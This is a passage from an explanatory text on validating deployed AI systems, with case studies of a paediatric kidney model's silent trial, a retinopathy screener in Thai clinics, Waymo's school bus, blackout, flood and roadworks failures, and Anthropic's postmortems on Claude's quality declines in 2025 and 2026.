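The infant kidney model from the first section, whose AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, shows how a silent trial can lead to a repair. Its developers at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto wanted to predict from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery, so that infants who didn't need it could avoid painful tests. They had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients and held out a random fifth for testing. They set the model's threshold to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys because a missed obstruction can do serious harm.

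From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on 523 new scans while the doctors treated the children as usual. It flagged every kidney as obstructed, including the 387 that were not. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, so reporting sensitivity alone would have hidden its failure to distinguish obstructed kidneys from unobstructed ones.

*The silent trial* describes how the team looked for the cause. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average against 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Both were plausible explanations, so the team gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney as extra inputs. This hardly helped. Then the team noticed that the training pictures had been JPEG files, whereas the new ones were PNG files. JPEG compression discards some detail and PNG does not. When the team saved the new pictures as JPEGs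 and loaded them again, most of the lost performance came back:

| Model and test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, held-out test | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original model, first silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added, first silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Pictures saved as JPEGs, first silent trial | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Retrained model, second silent trial | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

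The main fault was therefore training-serving skew in the pipeline, not the patients. The team could have exposed it before the trial by sending one scan through both the training and the live software, a comparison that Breck and colleagues recommend.

The team used the first silent trial to repair and then retrain the model, so those patients could no longer serve as an independent test. The team therefore ran a second trial on 711 new scans. The AUC was slightly higher than in the original test, but the specificity was lower. At the chosen threshold, the model still flagged nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys, and only about one in five flagged kidneys was obstructed.

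The team also checked whether the model worked for different groups of children. It caught all six obstructed kidneys among the girls. With so few cases, its miss rate for girls could still be as high as 39% by the formula for clean records in the first section, or higher if several scans came from the same child.

### What nurses in Thai clinics had to deal with

Nobody has to work with a model's outputs in a silent trial, so the trial can miss problems that arise in use. Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, illustrates this. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) describes a test of the system on 25,326 retinal photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them "gradable", or clear enough to assess. The test therefore measured how well the system read clear photographs, but not how often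 clinics could take them.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*). Before the system was introduced, nurses assessed the photographs with varying skill and then sent them to an eye specialist. The software was meant to give a quick and consistent answer. But it rejected photographs below its quality threshold, and the clinics often lacked the conditions for good ones. One problem was bright rooms, where pupils narrow and let less of the camera's light reach the retina.

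Rejecting a poor photograph is a reasonable precaution, because a guess could miss disease. But the nurse then has to try again or refer the patient without a result, and the patient may have to visit a specialist for no medical reason. An accuracy figure that leaves out rejected photographs does not reflect these problems. If a system rejects 20% of patients' photographs and is right about 95% of the rest, it gives a correct answer to only 76% of patients (0.80 × 95%).

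*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease in photographs, in a study of 7,651 patients in the Thai programme between December 2018 and March 2020. Specialists checked every photograph as a safeguard. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, for reasons that included disease, unreadable photographs and poor eyesight.

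A silent trial in these clinics could have counted the rejected photographs if someone had recorded them, but it could not have shown how nurses would fit retakes into a busy day, what they would tell a patient without a result, or whether patients would go to the specialist. Learning that requires watching people use the system, as Beede and colleagues did, preferably in a few clinics before it reaches the rest.

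A silent trial cannot show whether a sepsis alert improves patients' outcomes, because an alert helps only if somebody reads it, believes it and treats the patient sooner. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials for measuring how a model copes with new conditions, and randomised trials for measuring its effect on patients. The evidence that Epic's model benefits patients is thin. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggests better outcomes, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alert was introduced. That study compared patients before and after the introduction and identified sepsis cases by billing codes. If the alert led staff to diagnose milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even if the alert had saved no lives.

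### How well hospitals run silent trials

Many hospitals skip this stage. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them on their own patients. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers have also given silent evaluation less attention than model development or formal clinical studies.

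Hospitals that do run silent trials have no clear guidelines to follow, according to Adelaide University's summary of the review, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Tikhomirov said that some trials used measures with no clinical use, while others reported the bare minimum and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found a similar lack of evidence about what happens after these trials, including how hospitals monitor models in routine use and when they retire them.

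By contrast, the Toronto team also used its silent trial to ask practical questions. The team timed the software, which gave a prediction in under a minute, and asked families what they thought of it. Many questions on the team's published checklist concern people and routines, such as whether the tool slows down a clinic visit and whether staff can use it with little training.

McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduced CANAIRI, an international group of researchers writing guidance for silent trials, in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*. Melissa McCradden, who leads the group, told the trade magazine mivision that it would like such trials to become mandatory for hospitals that adopt AI tools. Such a rule would also have to specify what hospitals report, because a high AUC doesn't rule out frequent false alarms. The repaired kidney model has an AUC of 0.92 but flags nearly half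 of the unobstructed kidneys.

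## Waymo's robotaxis in blackouts, floods and roadworks

A hospital can run a sepsis model silently for months before anyone acts on its scores. A robotaxi company can do something similar while a trained specialist still sits in the car, but once that person gets out, the software's decisions directly control the vehicle. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. It has published much of its method for approving new software, and US law requires it to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Outsiders can therefore compare the tests with what happened on the road.

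### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo's paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which is also the legal standard for vehicles on US roads. Waymo therefore sets acceptance criteria for when the remaining risk is low enough, rather than trying to prove that its cars are free of risk. The criteria cover three classes of hazard: architectural, behavioural and in-service operational. Roughly, these come from how Waymo built the car, how the car drives, and how the company runs its fleet as a taxi service.

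Much of the evidence about driving comes from simulation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo tests a software release for one operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars may drive. Engineers assemble concrete scenarios for that domain and run the candidate release through each one in simulation. They check every run for a collision and for serious injury, then combine the results and compare them with the acceptance criteria. They also record how the domain differs from earlier ones and which scenarios they had to add. A car that drove past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone would pass on both measures, so Waymo needs other criteria to detect illegal or obstructive driving.

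Waymo also tests on closed courses and public roads. In November 2025 it began offering freeway rides with the same software and sensors it uses in the city, after further closed-course and simulated tests for highway conditions, according to CBT News' *Waymo launches first U.S. driverless freeway rides in major cities*. Once a release is on the road, the company checks whether the cars meet the metrics it used to approve the release, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

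In 2025 Waymo published twelve readiness criteria, which it applies before any safety-relevant software update, new service area or new type of vehicle. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the criteria together should establish that the software meets its requirements and performs well in the intended place and use, that the company has reduced the known risks, and that monitoring will catch new ones. Waymo considers no single measure sufficient, and the evidence includes qualitative judgements as well as numbers. An internal steering committee and an internal Safety Board oversee the decision to deploy.

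Scenarios that the cars almost never encounter are the hardest to collect. In 2026 Waymo introduced a generative world model, a program that produces an artificial street and updates it as the simulated car moves. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and readings for lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Engineers can replay a recorded drive with different actions, rearrange the road and the people on it, or add snow by typing a request. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac.

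A simulated flood is a useful test only if it looks and behaves much like a real one. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* reports two specialists' doubts. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, said that even the best simulators can't anticipate every hazard. He asked of AI that learns from artificial data, "Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and a former adviser to NHTSA, said that companies were not testing their world models enough.

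Waymo replied by citing its crash record and said that its internal benchmarks showed the highest realism to date. The crash record covers the whole service on the roads where it normally drives, so it is weak evidence of how realistic the simulated floods are. The benchmarks are more relevant, but they are the company's own. Waabi, another developer of driving software, reported a more direct check. It compared how a vehicle drives in the real world and in its simulator, and gave the simulator a realism score of 99.7%. However, nobody can run that comparison for a tornado, and simulating such rare scenes is the main reason for having a world model.

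### Why miles alone prove little about rare harm

The obvious alternative to simulation is to let the cars drive and count the crashes. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, worked out in *Driving to Safety* how far they would have to go. US roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule for clean records, a fleet would need

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

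without a single death before its operator could say with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than ordinary traffic. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. To show that a fleet was 20% safer than ordinary traffic, if it really was, would take about 11 billion miles.

Waymo's cars have driven about 271 million miles without a driver, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). This is just under RAND's first figure. But at the 2016 death rate, ordinary traffic would have had only about three deaths over this distance, and when the expected number is that small, chance alone can easily produce one death or five.

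Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 271 million miles is ample for comparing injury rates. But those miles cover many software releases, and no number of past miles can show that Waymo's next release is safe, because it may have a fault that earlier ones did not.

### School buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA, Waymo traces this to two software functions.

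One function kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The other predicted what other road users were about to do, and Waymo changed it in the release of 20 August 2025. With the new predictions, a car that was correctly waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. Earlier releases also had the first function, but it did not cause this behaviour.

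Separate tests of the two functions could easily have missed this, because the fault arose from the combination. A simulated bus that kept its stop arm out for a minute or two might have exposed it, provided that the whole system was running and that the test counted driving on as a failure even when nobody was hurt. (This is inference, since the form does not describe the tests that Waymo ran on the August release.)

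Monitoring found the fault fairly quickly. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then passed it. In October its engineers analysed a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October a company committee decided not to wait for the next regular release. After what the form calls "successful validation", Waymo sent the correction to the fleet in stages from 5 to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known event. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software.

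The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo had announced the software updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district asked Waymo to stay away from schools when children arrive and leave. Waymo refused, and said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

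In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the company's remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents known to NHTSA happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's response that it has received no citations since March.

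The update may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was widely on the road for about two months before the correction, while NHTSA's investigation continued for almost a year after it. If there were twice as many incidents over five times as many days, for example, the daily rate would have fallen by 60%. Measuring the update's effect would require dividing the incidents in each period by the number of stopped school buses that the cars met, but NHTSA has kept even the total number of incidents confidential. The later incidents do show that the correction did not end the behaviour. Waymo had found and removed one cause, and a validation built around that cause could succeed even if there was a second.

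### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Videos showed them stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it a day later.

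Waymo hasn't said how many requests came in or how many people were there to answer them, but an invented example shows how such a backlog grows. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day 15 arrive, and cars seldom wait long. In the blackout 30 arrive. The backlog then grows by 10 a minute, so after half an hour 300 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 300/20 = 15 minutes to get an answer. If a requests arrive each minute, the staff can answer s of them, and a is larger than s, then after t minutes

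delay = (a − s) × t / s.

After an hour, 600 requests are waiting and the delay is half an hour, although the staff are working as fast as ever. If the power then returns and arrivals drop to 5 a minute, clearing the backlog takes another 40 minutes.

A fleet can fail in an outage even if every car passes its own test. An engineer who tested a single car at a dark junction would see it stop, request confirmation, receive an answer within seconds and cross safely every time, even in a thousand tests. Growth alone can cause the fleet to fail, because a fleet that sends 15 requests a minute in an outage will send 30 if it doubles in size. This is consistent with Waymo's explanation that it introduced the confirmations as a precaution when the service was young and found that they worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, the company said it was adapting them to its current scale.

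Real queues may be worse than the formula predicts. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an article for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith points out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. A blocked car may also need help, so the delay may have created new requests. Smith also speculates that companies may be poor at deciding which requests to answer first when freeing one car would release several more. A power cut that also took down the mobile network would be harder to handle, because the cars could then get no help.

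The test for this problem is a load test, which software companies routinely run on websites. Engineers could simulate a thousand cars at dark junctions at once, send their requests to the real remote staff or a realistic model of them, and measure how long the cars wait. They could then inject a fault by cutting the connection. Waymo had already accepted the principle in 2023, when Favarò and colleagues wrote that, because the company runs an entire fleet, it can thoroughly assess the service only as a whole, including dispatch and remote assistance.

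Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. In the invented example, if this cut requests from 30 to 15 a minute, the backlog would disappear. It would also remove half of the human checks, so tests need to measure how safely the cars cross without them as well as the effect on the queue. The company also promised to revise its emergency plans and said it had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles.

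In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman argues that a company whose cars respond wrongly to a blackout should have to prove that they can handle an earthquake. He and Cummings want operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Fleet size is a sensible trigger because the trouble came from many cars requesting help at once, and a permit based on how individual cars drive would not account for that.

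### A flooded road

The flood problem came to light on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo vehicle reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The software might have passed a test of whether it could recognise flood water, because its error was to keep driving after detecting it.

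Waymo restricted its service the same day and decided four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, the company narrowed the cars' operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads at times and in places with a raised risk of flooding. NHTSA noted in its reply that the final remedy was still under development and told Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

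This kind of remedy is quick to apply because nobody has to retrain or validate a driving system first. In terms of the rainy-town example from the first section, it reduces the share of bad conditions but not the error rate in them. Suppose one trip in 100,000 would meet a flooded fast road and the restrictions prevent 95% of those encounters. One trip in two million would still meet one, and the car would be no better at dealing with it. The restrictions also depend on somebody foreseeing the flood, and a burst water main can flood a road even in dry weather.

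Waymo's world model can simulate flooded streets, and its published example shows a cul-de-sac with floating furniture. But the defect concerned faster roads, where the right response is less obvious because a car that stops suddenly may be hit from behind. Even a realistic simulated flood can serve as a test only if engineers decide beforehand what the car should do at each speed and depth.

### Freeway roadworks

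Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes or ramps in 2026. The company withdrew from freeways, but after it returned, its cars did so again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the spring incidents. Rivers (2026) reports the autumn figures from the later recall documents in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) gives the location on Highway 101.

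| Date in 2026 | Number | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 incidents | Cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks | Freeway restrictions until Waymo had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | 7 cars | Cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Freeway restrictions, then a recall with new software |
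| 1 October to 6 November | 8 incidents | Cars entered closed lanes | |
| 9 November | 3 incidents | Cars entered roadworks on Highway 101 | California's ban on 11 November, then a national pause |

Waymo said that in the May events its software may have failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. The June remedy improved recognition of roadworks, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it might be in a construction zone. The company also improved its advance information about planned roadworks and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered them. It began installing the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

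In November, the day after the three incidents on Highway 101, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder of Interstate 280 as it tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and pointed out that the roadworks incident had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". To return, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to situations including roadworks and emergency vehicles. Waymo noted that nobody had been hurt and there had been no collisions, and it also suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

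On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned the closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software to address this problem by 6 November. A tester could have checked for it by hiding a simulated officer behind a passing truck for a few seconds, much as the robot researchers disabled a camera halfway through a task.

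### What the June validation may have missed

Waymo has not published how it validated the June software, so what the validation missed can only be inferred from the sequence of events.

The first possibility is that it covered too few kinds of closure. The cars missed ramp signs in Phoenix, and a month later they drove between cones in the Bay Area. Waymo attributes the autumn incidents to "unusual circumstances". This pattern of failures would be expected if engineers fitted each correction to the closures that had just caused trouble. One way to check is to hold out a whole type of closure, as Navarro and colleagues did with unusual road layouts. For example, engineers could develop the correction with Phoenix's ramps and then test it on Californian cone layouts they had not used during development.

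The tests may also have lacked competing hazards. A car may handle a line of cones well on an empty road but swerve through them when a truck drifts into its lane. LIBERO-Pro2.0 showed with robot arms that two changes together can do far more harm than either does alone. Waymo blamed the priority given to other hazards in its form, so scenarios that combined roadworks with such hazards were the obvious ones to add in June. Perhaps Waymo added some, but the cars met different combinations in the autumn.

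Waymo's fleet had eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, or about one every four and a half days. If the fleet made, for illustration, 20,000 freeway trips a day, that would be one incident in 92,500 trips, and demonstrating a rate that low would take about 277,500 trips without an incident. No company could drive that many test trips before going back to freeways. But if only one trip in a hundred met a closed lane, the cars failed at one closure in 925, and about 2,800 closures without a failure would be enough. A simulator can produce that many, as long as they really differ from each other.

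A gradual return would not have helped much either. If Waymo had first sent 5% of its cars back to the freeways, as in a canary release, that group would have had about one incident every three months at the autumn's rate, so the company could have monitored it all summer without seeing one.

The failures also appear to cluster by date. The 13 spring incidents fell on only three days, and three more fell on 9 November. Clustering is expected because every car runs the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next is likely to mishandle it too. Human drivers also make mistakes at roadworks, but they don't all make the same one. The fleet's mileage therefore overstates how many independent tests it had faced. One safeguard would be to close a stretch of road to the rest of the fleet within a minute or so of the first car's mistake, and the company could test this separately.

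The June software may still have worked reasonably well. The number of vehicles affected rose from 3,871 in the first recall to 4,488 in the second, but the first covered only cars capable of driverless freeway driving, and Waymo may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn than in the spring. Without freeway mileage figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether incidents became rarer.

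### The crash record

Waymo's strongest argument is its crash record. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that over the 271 million miles, Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 injury crashes, against roughly 1,026 for human drivers. Loupia adds that the advantage was larger for pedestrians and cyclists, but warns that the results depend on the method.

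This is Waymo's own analysis, and the human figure is an estimate of what other drivers would have done on comparable roads. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's result for about 50 million miles: 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The two studies counted different kinds of crash, so 68% and 82% do not contradict each other. Differences this large are hard to explain by chance or by small errors in the comparison.

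So the testing methods that missed the school buses and the cones have also produced cars that injure far fewer people than human drivers do. Both can be true because rare conditions hardly affect an average. Suppose that roadworks made up 0.1% of a fleet's miles and that its cars had ten times the average human rate of injury crashes there. If they had 18% of the human rate everywhere else, their overall rate would be

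0.999 × 18% + 0.001 × 1,000% ≈ 19%

of the human one. The company would report 81% fewer injury crashes instead of 82%, and the people working behind the cones would be in serious danger. (The real cars have not hit anyone in roadworks, as far as Waymo has reported.)

Crash counts also leave out most of what went wrong. The closed freeway lanes and the 12 school bus citations involved no collisions, and Waymo's account of the blackout describes delays and congestion. None of this would worsen the company's safety figures, though a blocked street can delay an ambulance. Besides the collision at the junction with the officer, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, and two federal agencies are investigating.

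The crash record is the best evidence available to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi in the city. But a regulator deciding whether the cars may drive past road workers at night needs to know how often they fail at closed lanes and how many closures that rate is based on. Waymo has not published either figure.

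## Claude's loss of quality in 2025 and 2026

Police officers, school districts and bystanders noticed many of Waymo's faults because the cars were on public streets. A slight decline in a language model service is harder to notice, because each user sees only a few disappointing answers, and any of them could be due to a hard question or bad luck. Users of Claude, the language model made by the US company Anthropic, complained of worse answers in August and September 2025 and again in March and April 2026. Both times Anthropic found three separate causes and published a postmortem explaining what had gone wrong.

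All six causes were changes that engineers made to the system around Claude. None altered the model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed the model itself. Claude's earlier test scores were still accurate for the weights but no longer reflected what users were getting.

### How a server turns weights into words

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" 95% and spread the other 5% over thousands of tokens. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

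Each unlikely token has a tiny probability, but there are so many of them that the software would sometimes pick a nonsensical one. Anthropic prevents this with top-p sampling. The software takes tokens, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and picks only from those. This requires a fast way to find the most probable tokens, an operation called top-k.

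Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sells access to Claude directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users should get the same quality from every platform, so engineers have to validate each change on all of them.

### Requests on the wrong servers

On 5 August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers that engineers had configured for a future context window of one million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. These servers gave worse answers to ordinary short requests, for reasons the postmortem does not explain. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, accidentally sent more short requests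 to the misconfigured group. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers.

The routing was also "sticky": follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. One person could therefore get poor answers throughout a conversation while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Even a 0.8% misrouting rate affects many heavy users. If each request independently had that chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 50 would have a 33% chance of at least one misrouted request (1 − 0.992^50).

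Among the cloud services, the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September. The fix reached its own platforms and Google's by 16 September, and Amazon's later.

### Thai characters and missing tokens

On 25 August Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its TPU servers. A feature meant to speed up the software then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the answer. Some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some of the code Claude wrote had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers withdrew the change.

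The third fault had a longer history, beginning with numerical precision. Claude calculates token probabilities in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, but part of the TPU works natively in a 32-bit format that keeps about seven. The compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits for speed and left others at 16. As a result, two steps could produce different results for which token was most probable. As a simplified example, suppose one step records the highest probability as 0.3142 and another rounds the same token's probability to 0.31. If the software keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.3142, it discards the most probable one.

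In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the sampling code to remove a mismatch in precision. They also removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause of the dropped tokens.

The workaround had been hiding another fault. To save time, the software used an approximate version of top-k, which can make mistakes about the least probable tokens, where they hardly matter. But a compiler fault made it return completely wrong results for some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), so it could drop the most probable token.

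This fault was very hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The result also depended on which operations ran before or after, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same code gave correct results on CPUs, so testing it on an ordinary laptop would not have revealed the fault. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the new code from that model on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users had reported similar problems, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the fault on that model. It then switched to exact top-k and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

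A more direct test would compare approximate and exact top-k inside the full serving program, at every batch size in use, and count how often they select different tokens as the most probable, without anyone having to judge the quality of the answers.

### A million questions or eighty

Anthropic's usual checks before a release did not stop any of the three faults. These checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and a canary release to a small group. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. If a stray character breaks a program and Claude repairs it two steps later, a benchmark that scores only the finished program will record a success. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, in which chance differences can hide a real drop in quality.

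Anthropic has not published how much less accurate answers from the wrong server were. If they were 20 percentage points less likely to be correct, sending 0.8% of requests there would lower average accuracy by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points, for instance from 80% to 79.84%.

To find out how many test items it takes to detect such a drop, let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracy before and after, and give each version its own n items. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. That gives

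n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

| Where the test items go | Share misrouted | Drop in accuracy | Items needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic in early August | 0.8% | 0.16 points | about 980,000 |
| Ordinary traffic in the worst hour | 16% | 3.2 points | about 2,600 |
| Only the wrong servers | 100% | 20 points | about 80 |

Under these assumptions, a test would need nearly a million questions per version to detect the fault in the overall average, but only about 80 if engineers tested each group of servers separately. The difference comes from the 99.2% of answers that were fine and only added noise. A test on a separate, correctly configured server would have missed the fault no matter how many questions it used, because the routing went wrong only in production.

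Separating the groups works only if engineers know which groups to separate. They could easily list their server types, but they had no particular reason to sort answers by batch size before they found the compiler fault.

Some faults produce clearer evidence than a drop in score. A model that is working properly almost never puts Thai characters into an English answer about tax, so one example is enough to justify an investigation. If one answer in 1,000 contains such characters, a tester who checks 3,000 answers has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Software can do this check without knowing the correct answers. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

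Users had begun to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual level of criticism and did not open an investigation until late August. The three faults had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change. Privacy rules also limited the engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the faulty answers harder to find.

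### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints of 2026 to three changes in the software between the user and the model, which affected Claude Code and two related products. The company's API, which other firms' programs use to send requests straight to the model, was not affected, so a customer who ran a benchmark through it would have found the model as good as before.

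Anthropic made the first of these changes on 4 March, when it lowered Claude's default effort setting from "high" to "medium". The setting controls how long Claude reasons before it answers. More reasoning generally gives better answers, but it takes longer and uses up more of a subscriber's allowance. At "high", Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic knew the change would reduce quality somewhat, since its own tests of "medium" had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks.

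Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see, but most people stayed on medium. That is weak evidence that they preferred it, because people often leave defaults alone. On 7 April the company went back to a higher default after users said they would rather choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks. The internal tests had measured the loss of quality, but they could not show whether customers would accept it in return for speed. An A/B test might have shown this if the company had decided beforehand what to measure, such as how often people had to repeat a request.

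The change of 26 March contained a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can refer to its reasons for a particular edit. The servers keep a cache, a temporary store of text they have already processed, and clear it when a conversation is idle. A user who returned after more than an hour would have to pay for processing the whole conversation again. To reduce that cost, engineers decided to delete the old reasoning once, when the user returned.

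Instead, the software deleted Claude's earlier reasoning again on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. The deletions also stopped requests from matching the cache, so they cost more to process. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage allowances ran out too quickly. It corrected the error on 10 April.

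On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the product sends to the model with every conversation. Opus 4.7, released that day, tended to write at length. The line limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. Engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

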